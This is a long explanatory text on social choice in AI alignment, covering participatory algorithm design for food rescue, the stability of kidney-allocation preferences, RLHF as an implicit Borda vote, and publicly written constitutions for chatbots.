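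A project in Pittsburgh did consult the people involved, though the stakes were lower. The charity 412 Food Rescue collects surplus food from shops and other donors, and volunteers drive it to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Its dispatchers chose the recipients by hand, sometimes for more than 100 donations a day, and 20% of the organisations ended up with 70% of the donations. The charity wanted to share the food more fairly, but sending it to needier places might mean longer drives for the volunteers. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year helping the people involved design a program that would make this trade-off.

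Lee and colleagues built models for 23 participants: three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six donors and six volunteers (one of them a couple who took part together). All of them had volunteered to take part, and all but one were white. The people who eat the food did not take part, because the charity had no contact details for them and Lee and colleagues thought these people knew too little about the delivery process. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them instead.

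In the first session, each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation. The organisations differed in eight factors, including travel time, the poverty rate of the area and the time since the last donation. As in the car study, a computer learned a weight for each factor from the answers. Most participants later wrote their own rule by giving points to each factor, and 13 answered another 50 to 100 questions so that the computer could update its model.

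Finally, they answered 50 new questions. A researcher showed them the cases where the learned model and the written rule disagreed with each other or with their answers, without saying which was which, and asked them to choose between them. Ten of the 15 people who reached this stage chose the learned model. For the 14 with complete results, the learned models predicted 83% of the new answers on average and the written rules 78%. The learned models did far better than similar models of Moral Machine users, which scored 60%, perhaps because these participants knew the subject and had time to think about it. One volunteer's learned model scored only 56%, barely better than guessing, while her written rule scored 80%.

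The director of a shelter chose his written rule over the learned model, although the rule was 76% accurate and the model 90%, because he thought policy should rest on principles and not on reactions to single cases. A staff member favoured poor areas when she wrote her rule, but she favoured short drives when she compared pairs, a task that reminded her of real deliveries. She kept the learned model, saying that travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. It is hard to say which of her two models better represents her values, and a designer who had used only one method would never have noticed the difference.

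For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the available organisations, and a Borda count combines the rankings. All but one of the participants thought influence should depend on a person's role, and the average of their proposals set each group's share of the votes at 46% for staff, 24% for recipients, 19% for volunteers and 11% for donors. Each staff member had about 15 votes out of 100, and each recipient had three. A dispatcher sees the top 12 organisations, with an explanation of how each group ranked them, and makes the final choice.

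Lee and colleagues tested the program on 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared its choices with what the dispatchers had actually done.

| | Dispatchers | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Share of donations going to the bottom half of organisations | about 5% | about 20% |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Median poverty rate of the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

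In the simulation, the program gave more to poorer areas without lengthening the drives. But the simulation included only some of the constraints that dispatchers face, which probably made the program look better than it would in practice. The simulation also doesn't show that the votes caused the improvement. Lee and colleagues think the dispatchers' lopsided choices came partly from remembering the organisations they had used recently, and any program that tracked past donations could correct for that. A fairer test would compare the results with those of a program that the staff had designed alone.

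The evidence about trust relates more directly to participation. All the participants said the charity's openness to different groups made them see the program and the charity as fairer. The staff had assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short drives, and learned that some didn't. But one volunteer lost some trust in the charity after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food. She also doubted whether everyone had put as much effort into their models as she had. These are the views of a small group who had volunteered for a long project and were talking to the people running it.

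Lee and colleagues did not show the program working in daily use. They built it into the charity's software, but participants tried it on a researcher's laptop, and *WeBuildAI* lists a field trial as the next step. Food Rescue Hero's *harnessing data for fairer food distribution* describes a later tool, Suggested Nonprofits, which 412 Food Rescue uses to help dispatchers send donations to newer or underserved organisations. It is unclear whether the participants' models play any part in it.

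### The same question on another day

Both projects assume that people would give much the same answers a week later. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by asking online participants to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 questions, six of which were repeated every time, with the patients and their features reordered so that people wouldn't recognise them. Three of the repeated questions were meant to be easy and three hard. The analysis covers 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, after many others had dropped out.

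A participant's stability on a question is the share of times they gave their more common answer, so it can't fall below 50%. Stability was at least 99% on the easy questions, 86–88% on the three hard questions in the second study, and 90% on the one question that strongly divided participants in the first study. The abstract reports instability of 10–18%, but the tables show 10–14%. Allowing for variation between participants, two answers from the same person to the same hard question differed about one time in five. Only five of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time on all six questions.

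People who changed their answers to the same question don't seem to have been careless. They took longer to give their unusual answers than their usual ones, for instance 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one hard question. They also changed their answers more often when their other answers implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims. The Bradley–Terry model predicts this, so some inconsistency is compatible with fixed priorities.

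Boerstler and colleagues argue that the priorities change as well. They fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, predictions from two models of the same person matched on 80% of the pairs, compared with 73% for models of two different people. For a simulated participant who always followed one strict rule, the match was 89%.

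This doesn't prove that people's priorities change, because a person with fixed priorities who wavers on close calls would also fall short of 89%. The small gap between 80% and 73% is also less surprising because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions, while the models of the same person used one session each and so contain more random error.

A later study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), tries to separate changes of mind from noise by repeating six kidney questions twice within each session as well as across sessions. If a person's answers differ within an hour, the difference is probably noise. If the answers are consistent within each session but differ between sessions, the person may have changed their mind. The study also finds that models' errors grow over time for participants with unstable answers.

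### How people say they decide

A model can predict someone's answers without reasoning the way they do. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public in 2024. Each person explained which features of a patient should count and then talked through three choices, two of them from the hard questions in the stability study.

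Half of the people interviewed used thresholds or other rules that a weighted sum can't express. Some considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many. Others ignored time on the waiting list until it approached five years, because the interviewer had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. For some, the importance of one feature depended on another. For example, dependents mattered only if the patient was young. Four people changed their opinion about a feature during the conversation, and six said they were unsure of some judgments.

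One participant looked first at the years of life a patient would gain, and at dependents only if the years were close. Suppose that "close" means a difference of less than five years, and consider three patients:

| Patient | Years gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 14 | 1 |
| C | 18 | 0 |

Patient A beats B and B beats C on dependents, but C beats A because an eight-year difference is too large to ignore. One person's preferences therefore form a cycle like Condorcet's. A model that gives each patient a single score cannot reproduce this cycle, however much data it has.

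Simple models often predict people's choices well. Lee and colleagues tried neural networks and decision trees on the food questions, but a weighted sum was the most accurate. With about 100 answers per person, a more flexible model may have too little data to learn from. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) proposes a compromise between simple and flexible models, in which the model learns a rule for how each person treats each feature. These models predict kidney decisions at least as well as other models.

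The strongest reason to care about the misfit is what happens in unusual cases, rather than average accuracy. A weighted sum that adds points for each dependent could rank a patient with eight children above almost anyone else, even if it had learned from a person who only cared whether a patient had any. The eight weights in the kidney exchange study avoid this problem because each kind of patient has its own score. But that works only because there are eight kinds, and real patients vary far more. Most of the interviewees thought AI could be useful in kidney allocation, and 17 of the 20 wanted it used cautiously, with a good deal of human oversight.

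### What averaging can't remove

Random changes in people's answers average out over a large group, but Boerstler and colleagues doubt that averaging is enough to deal with instability. On one hard question, participants chose patient A 52.9% of the time, and the researchers argue that instability makes it difficult to be certain that A is the popular choice. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only 52 participants. Even if they had all answered consistently, the figure could easily have been ten points higher or lower with a different 52 people. With 289 workers, averaging is probably enough to keep random changes from altering the order of the eight patients.

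Averaging also hides whether the public is split or undecided. If nobody can decide, a lottery should offend no one, but if there are two camps, nearly half the public loses every time the majority's choice breaks the tie. To distinguish these cases, a survey has to ask the same person the same question more than once. On this question, two answers from the same person differed about one time in five, and two answers from different people differed about one time in two, which suggests that there are mostly two camps.

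Answers from before and after some changes of mind shouldn't be averaged together. One volunteer in the food project had favoured large organisations in some answers and small ones in others. Writing a rule then led the volunteer to conclude that size shouldn't matter. Averaging the early answers with the later ones would dilute a considered view with a confused one. Lee and colleagues therefore let people retrain their models on new answers.

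Averaging helps least when there are few voters. Three staff members hold 46% of the votes in the food program, so if one of them answers poorly one afternoon, about 15% of the total vote is affected. Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating difficult questions on different days when the stakes are high, and *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes sampling people's kidney preferences repeatedly over time. Repeating questions would be difficult with a million website visitors, but with three staff members it would take only a few extra hours.

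## Language-model training as a hidden vote

The food charity in Pittsburgh deliberately chose a Borda count and decided how many votes each group should have. Companies that train chatbots also combine the judgments of people who disagree, but they use a training formula and may not notice that they are holding a vote. Under idealised conditions, this formula is also a Borda count.

### How RLHF works

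RLHF begins with a language model that can already write fluent answers. First, annotators see a prompt with two answers and pick the one that better meets a criterion such as being helpful or harmless.

In the second step, a computer trains a reward model, which is usually a language model adapted to return a single number for any prompt and answer. The training uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with the reward r as the score. If an annotator preferred answer y to answer z, the loss for that comparison is

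−log σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t)

The loss is close to zero when the preferred answer has a much higher reward, and it grows as the gap shrinks or reverses. Training minimizes the total loss. Because one network scores every answer, it can also score answers that no annotator has seen.

In the third step, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to maximise

average reward − λ × drift

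Drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and λ (lambda) sets the price of moving. Without this penalty, the model would learn to give only the answer with the highest reward, even if the reward model had scored it wrongly. At the best solution, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

old probability × e^(r/λ)

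A low λ magnifies small differences in reward. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.5, the higher-reward answer ends up with 62% of the probability when λ is 1 and over 99% when λ is 0.1.

Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows that under idealised conditions this method reaches the same solution as training with a reward model, so what follows also applies to it.

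### Why the result is a Borda count

Suppose a user asks for a dinner idea. Answer A is a lentil curry recipe, B is a mushroom pasta recipe, and C is the same recipe as B in slightly clumsier words. Of the annotators, 55% rank the answers A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (curry) | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 |
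| B (pasta) | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 |
| C (clumsier pasta) | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 |

A wins both its majority contests, so it is the Condorcet winner. But B has the highest Borda score, and a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to these comparisons gives B the highest reward.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the two orders always match if annotators compare all pairs equally often and every answer can have any score. At the best fit, a small change to any one score no longer reduces the loss. By calculus, this means that for every answer y

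average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average of P(y over z)

The averages run over all answers z, including y itself, and comparing y with itself counts as half a win. The right-hand side is y's actual win rate, which rises with y's Borda score. The left-hand side is the win rate the fitted model predicts for y, which is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer. So if one answer has a higher Borda score than another, it must also have a higher reward.

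In the dinner example, the best fit puts B's reward 0.53 above A's and 1.52 above C's, which predicts that B beats A in 63% of comparisons and C in 82%. B actually beats A in 45% of comparisons and C in all of them, so the fit matches B's average win rate of 72.5% but neither of the individual rates. If the three answers are equally likely before training and λ is 0.2, the trained model will give answer B, which suggests the pasta, 93% of the time, although most annotators prefer the curry.

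This isn't obviously a mistake, since nobody ranks B last and 45% of the annotators rank A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count tends to favour broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones. Its critics complain that this tendency rewards blandness.

A common way of cleaning the data changes the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems replace the annotators' split on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. A then wins every comparison with B and C, and B wins every comparison with C, so the reward model ranks A first, following the Copeland rule. The winner changes from pasta to curry, even if the engineer only meant to remove noise.

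### A clumsy copy that decides the winner

If C is removed from the dinner example, A beats B by 55% to 45%. Including C makes B the winner, even though C is nobody's first choice and does not make B any better, because every annotator gives B a win over C.

Political parties seldom nominate two nearly identical candidates, but language models produce paraphrases all the time, so the rewards can depend on how many versions of an answer happened to be in the data. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) propose giving less weight to answers with close neighbours. They treat all possible answers as points in a space and assign each point to the nearest answer in the data. An answer's weight is the share of the space it receives, so near-duplicates split a share. They then multiply the loss for each comparison by the weights of both answers. They prove that with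 these weights, adding a near-duplicate hardly changes the rewards.

The repair doesn't make the curry win, however. With a weight of ½ on A and ¼ on each version of the pasta, B still wins, with a weighted win rate of 0.6 to A's 0.525. The proof assumes that people treat similar answers similarly, so annotators comparing two near-duplicates should split almost evenly. But in the example they all prefer B to C, no matter how small the difference. If they split evenly, A would win without any repair, with a Borda score of 0.55 to 0.475 for each version of the pasta.

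A true duplicate can still change the winner when there are three different dishes. Suppose the curry beats both the pasta and a bean soup by 60% to 40%, and the pasta beats the soup by 75% to 25%. The curry has the highest Borda score, 0.6 to the pasta's 0.575. If a second, equally good version of the soup recipe is added to the data, the curry stays at 0.6 but the pasta rises to 0.633 and wins. The repair works in this case, because giving each soup half the usual weight restores the original scores.

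Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and also played three types of annotator, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. When the researchers added near-duplicate descriptions, the topic with the highest average reward changed from romance to art under the standard method, while the weighted method's rewards hardly changed. They designed this case to show the problem and don't claim to know how common it is. The weighted method also requires the designer to choose a measure of similarity between answers, and it is hard to choose one neutrally. For example, two recipes that differ in one word may be near-duplicates, but if that word is "peanut", the difference matters to people with allergies.

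### Information the reward model never gets

A reward model's inputs include the prompt and the answer, but usually not who made the comparison or why. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' choices but isn't among those inputs. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its customers' feedback. Most of the customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This saves most users a few seconds, but a poorer student may miss out on a college place as a result.

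The instructions given to annotators can also be hidden context. In a dataset from Anthropic, some annotators chose the more helpful of two answers and others chose the less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half of the data and on both halves together. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

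| Training data | Scored the harmful answer above the safe one | Agreed with annotators about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Training the reward model on data about both helpfulness and harmlessness in effect created a vote between the two criteria. Harmful answers won a quarter of the time because they were often more helpful.

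The researchers' remedy is a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores. The range should be wide where annotators' criteria conflict, and a cautious designer can judge each answer by the bottom of its range. In one version, doing so reduced harmful choices to 13.4%, while agreement about helpfulness fell only to 66.2%. The same version made harmful choices 32.1% of the time when answers were judged by their average scores, so the lower rate depends on using the bottom of the range. These tests measured the reward models' scores, and a chatbot trained with those models might behave differently.

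Hidden context also gives annotators a reason to lie, because a Borda count can reward lying. If the curry's supporters in the dinner example claimed to prefer the clumsy pasta recipe (C) to the good one (B), B's score would fall from 0.725 to 0.45, C would score 0.5, and the curry would win with 0.55. Paid annotators rarely have much reason to do this, but an organised group of users rating a chatbot's answers might.

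### Overruling a unanimous vote

The Borda proof assumed that every answer can have any score. Real reward models calculate the score from features of the answer, which lets them score answers they haven't seen before but can also cause a more basic failure. If every voter prefers one option to another, every standard voting rule ranks the preferred option higher. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove that a reward model can rank the preferred option lower, even when it has every annotator's complete ranking. Their proof covers models whose reward is a weighted sum of features, with the Bradley–Terry loss or any of a wide family of similar losses.

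A version of their construction has three main answers with two features each, which we can call detail and warmth:

| Answer | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 |

Sixty percent of the annotators like detail and like warmth much more, so they rank the answers a, b, c. The other 40% dislike detail and don't care about warmth, so they rank them c, b, a. The annotators therefore split 60% to 40% on every pair, and the best fit puts b's reward halfway between those of a and c. Going from c to b adds one unit of detail and one of warmth, while going from b to a adds only one unit of detail. Both steps must raise the reward by the same amount, so the weight on warmth must be zero.

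We can extend the example by adding a slightly less detailed version of each answer and making the new version of c slightly warmer as well. Everyone prefers the new version of c to the original, some for its warmth and others for its brevity. But the reward model has learned to favor detail and ignore warmth, so it ranks the new version lower. Training on this unanimous comparison moves the weights in the right direction, but the two versions are so similar that the effect is too small to change the ranking.

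Ge and colleagues propose a replacement based on the Copeland rule. It fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the answers that some set of weights could put there and chooses the one with the highest Copeland score. The resulting ranking never contradicts a unanimous preference. They describe their results as theoretical and don't claim that the replacement would train better chatbots.

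This failure seems less alarming than it sounds. In the construction, the reward model misorders two almost identical answers, and that would do a user little harm. Real reward models also learn their features instead of taking them as given, although Halpern and colleagues report that later work extends the result to richer models. The theorem doesn't establish how often real models fail this way. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes a practical training method that violates unanimous and majority preferences less often than a Bradley–Terry model with the same weighted-sum form.

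### How strongly people care

As in the car and kidney studies, comparisons are a poor guide to how strongly people care. How consistently each person chooses gives some indication, but RLHF loses that information because it pools everyone's comparisons.

Suppose 19% of annotators get 1 unit of benefit from answer A and none from B, while the other 81% get 0.1 units from B and none from A. They choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, and when the benefits differ by a full unit, they pick the answer that is worse for them 1% of the time. The first group then chooses A 99% of the time, but the second group chooses B only 61% of the time because its preference is weak. Overall, each answer wins about half of the comparisons, as it would if every annotator were indifferent, even though A provides an average benefit of 0.19 units and B only 0.08.

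Gölz and colleagues measure the resulting loss by a method's distortion, which is the highest average benefit that any policy could achieve divided by the average benefit that the method achieves, in the worst possible case. They assume that everyone's benefits lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula with the same sharpness η (eta):

P(x over y) = σ(η × (benefit of x − benefit of y))

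If people make an error 1% of the time when the difference is as large as possible, η is about 4.6. When each person makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (η/2) × (1 + e^−η) / (1 − e^−η)

which is about 2.34 for this η. In other words, even unlimited data from a perfect voting rule may leave people with less than half of the benefit they could have had.

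| Method | Without a drift penalty | With a drift penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible guarantee | D (2.34) | D (2.34) |
| RLHF | Worse than D, at most D² (5.5) | Can grow exponentially with η |
| Nash learning | D (2.34) | D (2.34) |

RLHF does much worse with a drift penalty because the reward model can learn little about the answers the language model must choose among. Suppose annotators mostly compare ordinary answers with an excellent one that the starting model almost never gives. The reward model then learns how each ordinary answer fares against the excellent one, but little about how the ordinary answers compare with each other. The penalty keeps the language model close to where it started, so it has to choose among the ordinary answers. Gölz and colleagues also show that RLHF's distortion has no upper limit if the two answers in a pair need not be selected independently.

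These bounds describe worst cases. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the starting model itself generates the answers being compared, which would avoid the mismatch. The bounds also assume that a unit of benefit means the same for everyone, which can't be confirmed from comparisons, either here or in the car study. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

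Asking people for slightly more information may be better than looking for a cleverer voting rule. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of voter in a population and their proportions. The time people take to answer can also indicate how strongly they feel.

### Letting answers compete directly

A single score per answer can't represent majority preferences that form a cycle. Maximal lotteries avoid this problem by giving each answer a probability instead of choosing a single winner. They can be defined using a game in which two players each pick an answer in secret. A player's payoff is the share of annotators who prefer that player's answer minus the share who prefer the opponent's. A maximal lottery is a way of picking at random that doesn't lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

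Suppose A beats B by 60% to 40%, B beats C by 70% to 30%, and C beats A by 55% to 45%. The maximal lottery picks A with probability 4/7, B with 1/7 and C with 2/7. An opponent who always picks A gains 20 points when the lottery picks B, which happens one time in seven, and loses 10 points when it picks C, which happens two times in seven. That opponent breaks even on average, as does one who always picks B or always picks C. If one answer beats all the others, the lottery always picks it. In the dinner example it picks the curry, whether or not the clumsy pasta recipe is among the options.

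Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to whole language models. It replaces the reward model with a model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. The language model then trains against versions of itself to reach a policy that no permitted rival beats on average. The drift penalty applies to both the policy and its rival.

This explains the guarantee that Gölz and colleagues prove. If no permitted policy beats the trained one, the trained policy wins at least half of its comparisons with the policy that has the highest average benefit. Two policies that each win half of their comparisons with the other can differ in benefit by at most a factor of D. The argument doesn't depend on how the designer chose the pairs for comparison or on the starting model.

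The method has several drawbacks. Training must find an equilibrium between competing policies, which is harder than maximizing a score. When preferences form a cycle, two users with the same question may get different answers. The lottery also doesn't help minorities when one answer has majority support. In the dinner example, the 45% who prefer pasta never get it, whereas RLHF would have chosen pasta.

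Halpern and colleagues point out that adding an exact copy of an answer doesn't affect the lottery, but adding a near-duplicate can, however close it is to the original. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, study lotteries as a way to pick the best language models from people's comparisons. They find that lotteries can favour models that do very badly on some tasks or for some groups of users, and propose a version that protects against the worst plausible shift in the data.

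### The case for choosing the rule openly

Since RLHF already combines people's preferences, Conitzer and colleagues argue that designers should do it deliberately, using what social choice theorists know about voting. Designers would have to say who gives feedback, in what form, and how the training combines it. They could recruit annotators the way some governments recruit citizens' assemblies, so that the group resembles the people the system affects. They could let annotators choose whether to compare answers, grade them or write comments. On a controversial question, the system could offer a few answers that together represent the range of opinion. A written list of principles doesn't remove the need for these decisions, because someone still has to decide who writes it.

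Conitzer and colleagues expect that the system would be fairer because more people would have a say, that its feedback on factual questions would be more accurate because a diverse group is less likely to miss something, and that more people would accept the result. They support the claim about accuracy with research on voting over facts, but the claims about fairness and acceptance are mostly predictions. The Pittsburgh participants did see their charity as fairer, but it is unclear whether a chatbot's users would care as much about the voting rule behind its answers.

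The argument for openness holds even without these benefits. In the dinner example, fitting the raw comparisons selects one answer and fitting the majority's choices selects another, so there is no neutral default. Someone has to choose between the methods, and it seems better for that person to know they are choosing.

### Noise or real disagreement

If annotators disagreed only because of noise, as standard RLHF assumes, the choice of voting rule would hardly matter. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when random variation affects every answer in the same way, the reward model ranks answers by their average benefit, as designers intend. In that case, the majority would also favour the better answer in every pair, so the Borda and Copeland rules would produce the same ranking.

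Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, make the most developed case for doubting annotators' answers, drawing on decades of survey research. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave what looked like random answers. People also make up preferences on the spot, and they understand words differently, so one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that researchers should check whether answers express real preferences before arguing about how to combine them. They don't claim that all disagreement is noise, and they accept that many answers do express real preferences, especially when one response is clearly better.

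Their evidence suggests that the problem is more than random error. In two datasets of human feedback, inconsistent answers leaned in particular directions, so averaging would not remove the effect. When they excluded the most inconsistent annotators, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. But excluding these annotators also denies them a vote, and someone who finds a question difficult may answer it inconsistently because they see both sides.

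Researchers on the other side treat much of the disagreement as a real difference in values. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends that datasets keep each annotator's answers instead of publishing only the majority's choice, but admits that it is hard to tell differences of opinion from mistakes. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines 10,461 comparisons and finds that two experts judging the same pair of answers disagreed 50.1% of the time, but that rate alone doesn't show whether the cause was carelessness, different values or close calls. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), on the labelling of hate speech, notes that even with three annotators, a two-to-one split may only mean that one person misread the post.

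Asking the same person the same question repeatedly, as the kidney studies did, is a better test, and Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend it. But people who answer consistently and still disagree with each other may only have understood the question differently, which talking to them may reveal. The share of disagreement that is noise probably varies by question, so a designer who treats all disagreement alike will misjudge some of it.

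### Experiments on trained models

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) tests these choices most directly. It varies which demographic groups give feedback, what rating scale they use, and whether the training data keep disagreements or replace them with a consensus. According to a summary in *Hidden Consensus* (2026), all these choices can change how the trained model behaves. *Hidden Consensus* adds that keeping disagreements in the data may achieve little if training still ends by selecting one answer where several would be acceptable.

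Who votes may matter more than how the votes are counted. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) trains models on PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, and compares using everyone's feedback with giving priority to a representative panel. The strictest panel method produced the top-ranked model under all five scoring methods, including the Borda count, the Copeland rule and a Bradley–Terry model. The advantage was greater for larger models. However, the experiment used these scoring methods only to judge the finished models, so it doesn't show what would happen if training used a different rule.

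Comparing only a few models can also make the choice of annotators seem not to matter. *Whose Gold?* ranks six language models by the preferences of either crowdworkers or experts, and the order stays much the same even though the two groups often disagree about individual answers. The six models may differ too much in quality for the disagreement to affect their order much. But the paper estimates that the same disagreement would have a 0.86 probability of changing a ranking of ten models.

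To isolate the effect of the voting rule, researchers would need to train otherwise identical chatbots on the same comparisons, one with a Borda-like loss and another with a Copeland-like loss. Until recently this was awkward because the Copeland rule counts whole victories, which gives a training algorithm no useful gradient. *Differential Voting* (2026) makes the experiment much easier by supplying smooth approximations of the Copeland rule and of the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual preferences.

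## Letting the public write a model's principles

A reward model fitted to thousands of comparisons contains value judgments that nobody wrote down. Some developers instead write a list of principles and have a language model apply it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such a list much more easily than the choices of anonymous annotators. The public can also write the list. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to choose principles for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained a model on the chosen principles.

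### How written principles steer training

Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, is a variant of RLHF in which a language model makes some of the comparisons, using a list of principles called the constitution. For each prompt in a database, a grader model compares two possible answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, such as "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive." The reward model learns what counts as harmless from these choices and what counts as helpful from human comparisons. Reinforcement learning then works as usual.

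Because the grader applies one principle at a time, conflicting principles produce conflicting comparisons. If a user asks how to get into a locked shed, the grader may prefer one answer under a principle about being as helpful as possible, and the other under a principle against encouraging unlawful acts. Training then in effect combines these comparisons by voting, as it does with annotators' comparisons in ordinary RLHF. Halpern and colleagues add that choosing the principles also means combining people's views.

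### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the public's constitution came about. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The organisers supplied 21 example statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to cast at least 30 votes before adding a statement. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

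Moderators cut the statements to 275. Polis then sorted the participants by their voting patterns into two groups, with about 65% of people in group A and 35% in group B. The researchers scored each statement by its group-aware consensus, or GAC:

GAC = (share of group A who agree) × (share of group B who agree)

Multiplying the shares penalises a statement that one group dislikes, as two invented statements show:

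| | Group A | Group B | Everyone | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 99% | 65% | 87% | 0.64 |
| Statement Y | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |

X has slightly more support overall, but Y has the higher score. To decide how many statements to keep, the researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so only Y would have been kept.

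*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The formula addresses much of this objection, because a statement fails if fewer than 72.3% of either group agree with it. About a tenth of all participants could therefore block a statement if they all belonged to group B. But the formula protects only the groups that Polis finds. If 5% of each group opposed a statement and everyone else agreed, it would still pass with a score of 0.90. The scores are also rough, because the 275 statements averaged at most 139 votes each, so chance probably decided some cases near the cut-off.

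Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The finished constitution has 75 principles. Agreement was generally high, with a median GAC of 0.70, but two opposing statements did not get enough support across the two groups. One put the common good above individual rights, and the other put individual liberty above collective welfare.

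### What the public's principles changed

About half of the concepts in the public's constitution also appear in Anthropic's. The public's version puts more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often describes behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid. Anthropic's constitution has four principles about not offending people from non-Western or less wealthy societies, while the American public's has no principles that mention these groups. This is a reason to be careful about using one country's principles for a product that people use everywhere.

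Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the prompts and the human comparisons about helpfulness.

| | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (MMLU test) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K test) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo points) | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness (Elo points) | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

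The Elo points come from people who chatted with two models at once and chose the better answer. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a 22-point lead wins about 53% of the time, so even the one visible difference is small.

The public's model showed less bias than the other model in all nine categories of BBQ, including disability and physical appearance. BBQ tests social bias by asking questions without giving enough information to answer them and checking whether the model falls back on a stereotype. The emphasis on accessibility in the public's constitution may explain the result for disability. The constitution also discourages answering without high confidence, which may have helped because the correct response on BBQ is not to guess. Some of the difference may also be chance, since there was only one model per constitution.

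A test of political leaning compared the models' answers on opinion surveys with those of various American groups. Both models' answers were slightly closer to those of liberals than to those of conservatives. The public's model was two to three percentage points less representative of every group, from very conservative to very liberal, probably because its answers gave no opinion more often. This result doesn't conflict with the public's principles, because people who want an impartial chatbot don't necessarily want one that shares their opinions.

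None of these tests checked whether the models followed their principles. According to *C3AI* (2025), nobody had yet investigated how well a model trained this way follows each principle. Individual answers offer some hints. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model replied that it had no view on controversial claims.

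### Choices the public didn't make

Anthropic's 2023 blog post *Collective Constitutional AI* lists the decisions that the organisers made themselves. They admitted only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it, because participants in earlier trials had submitted off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues thought this would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But having heard of ChatGPT is a much weaker condition than the one they used.

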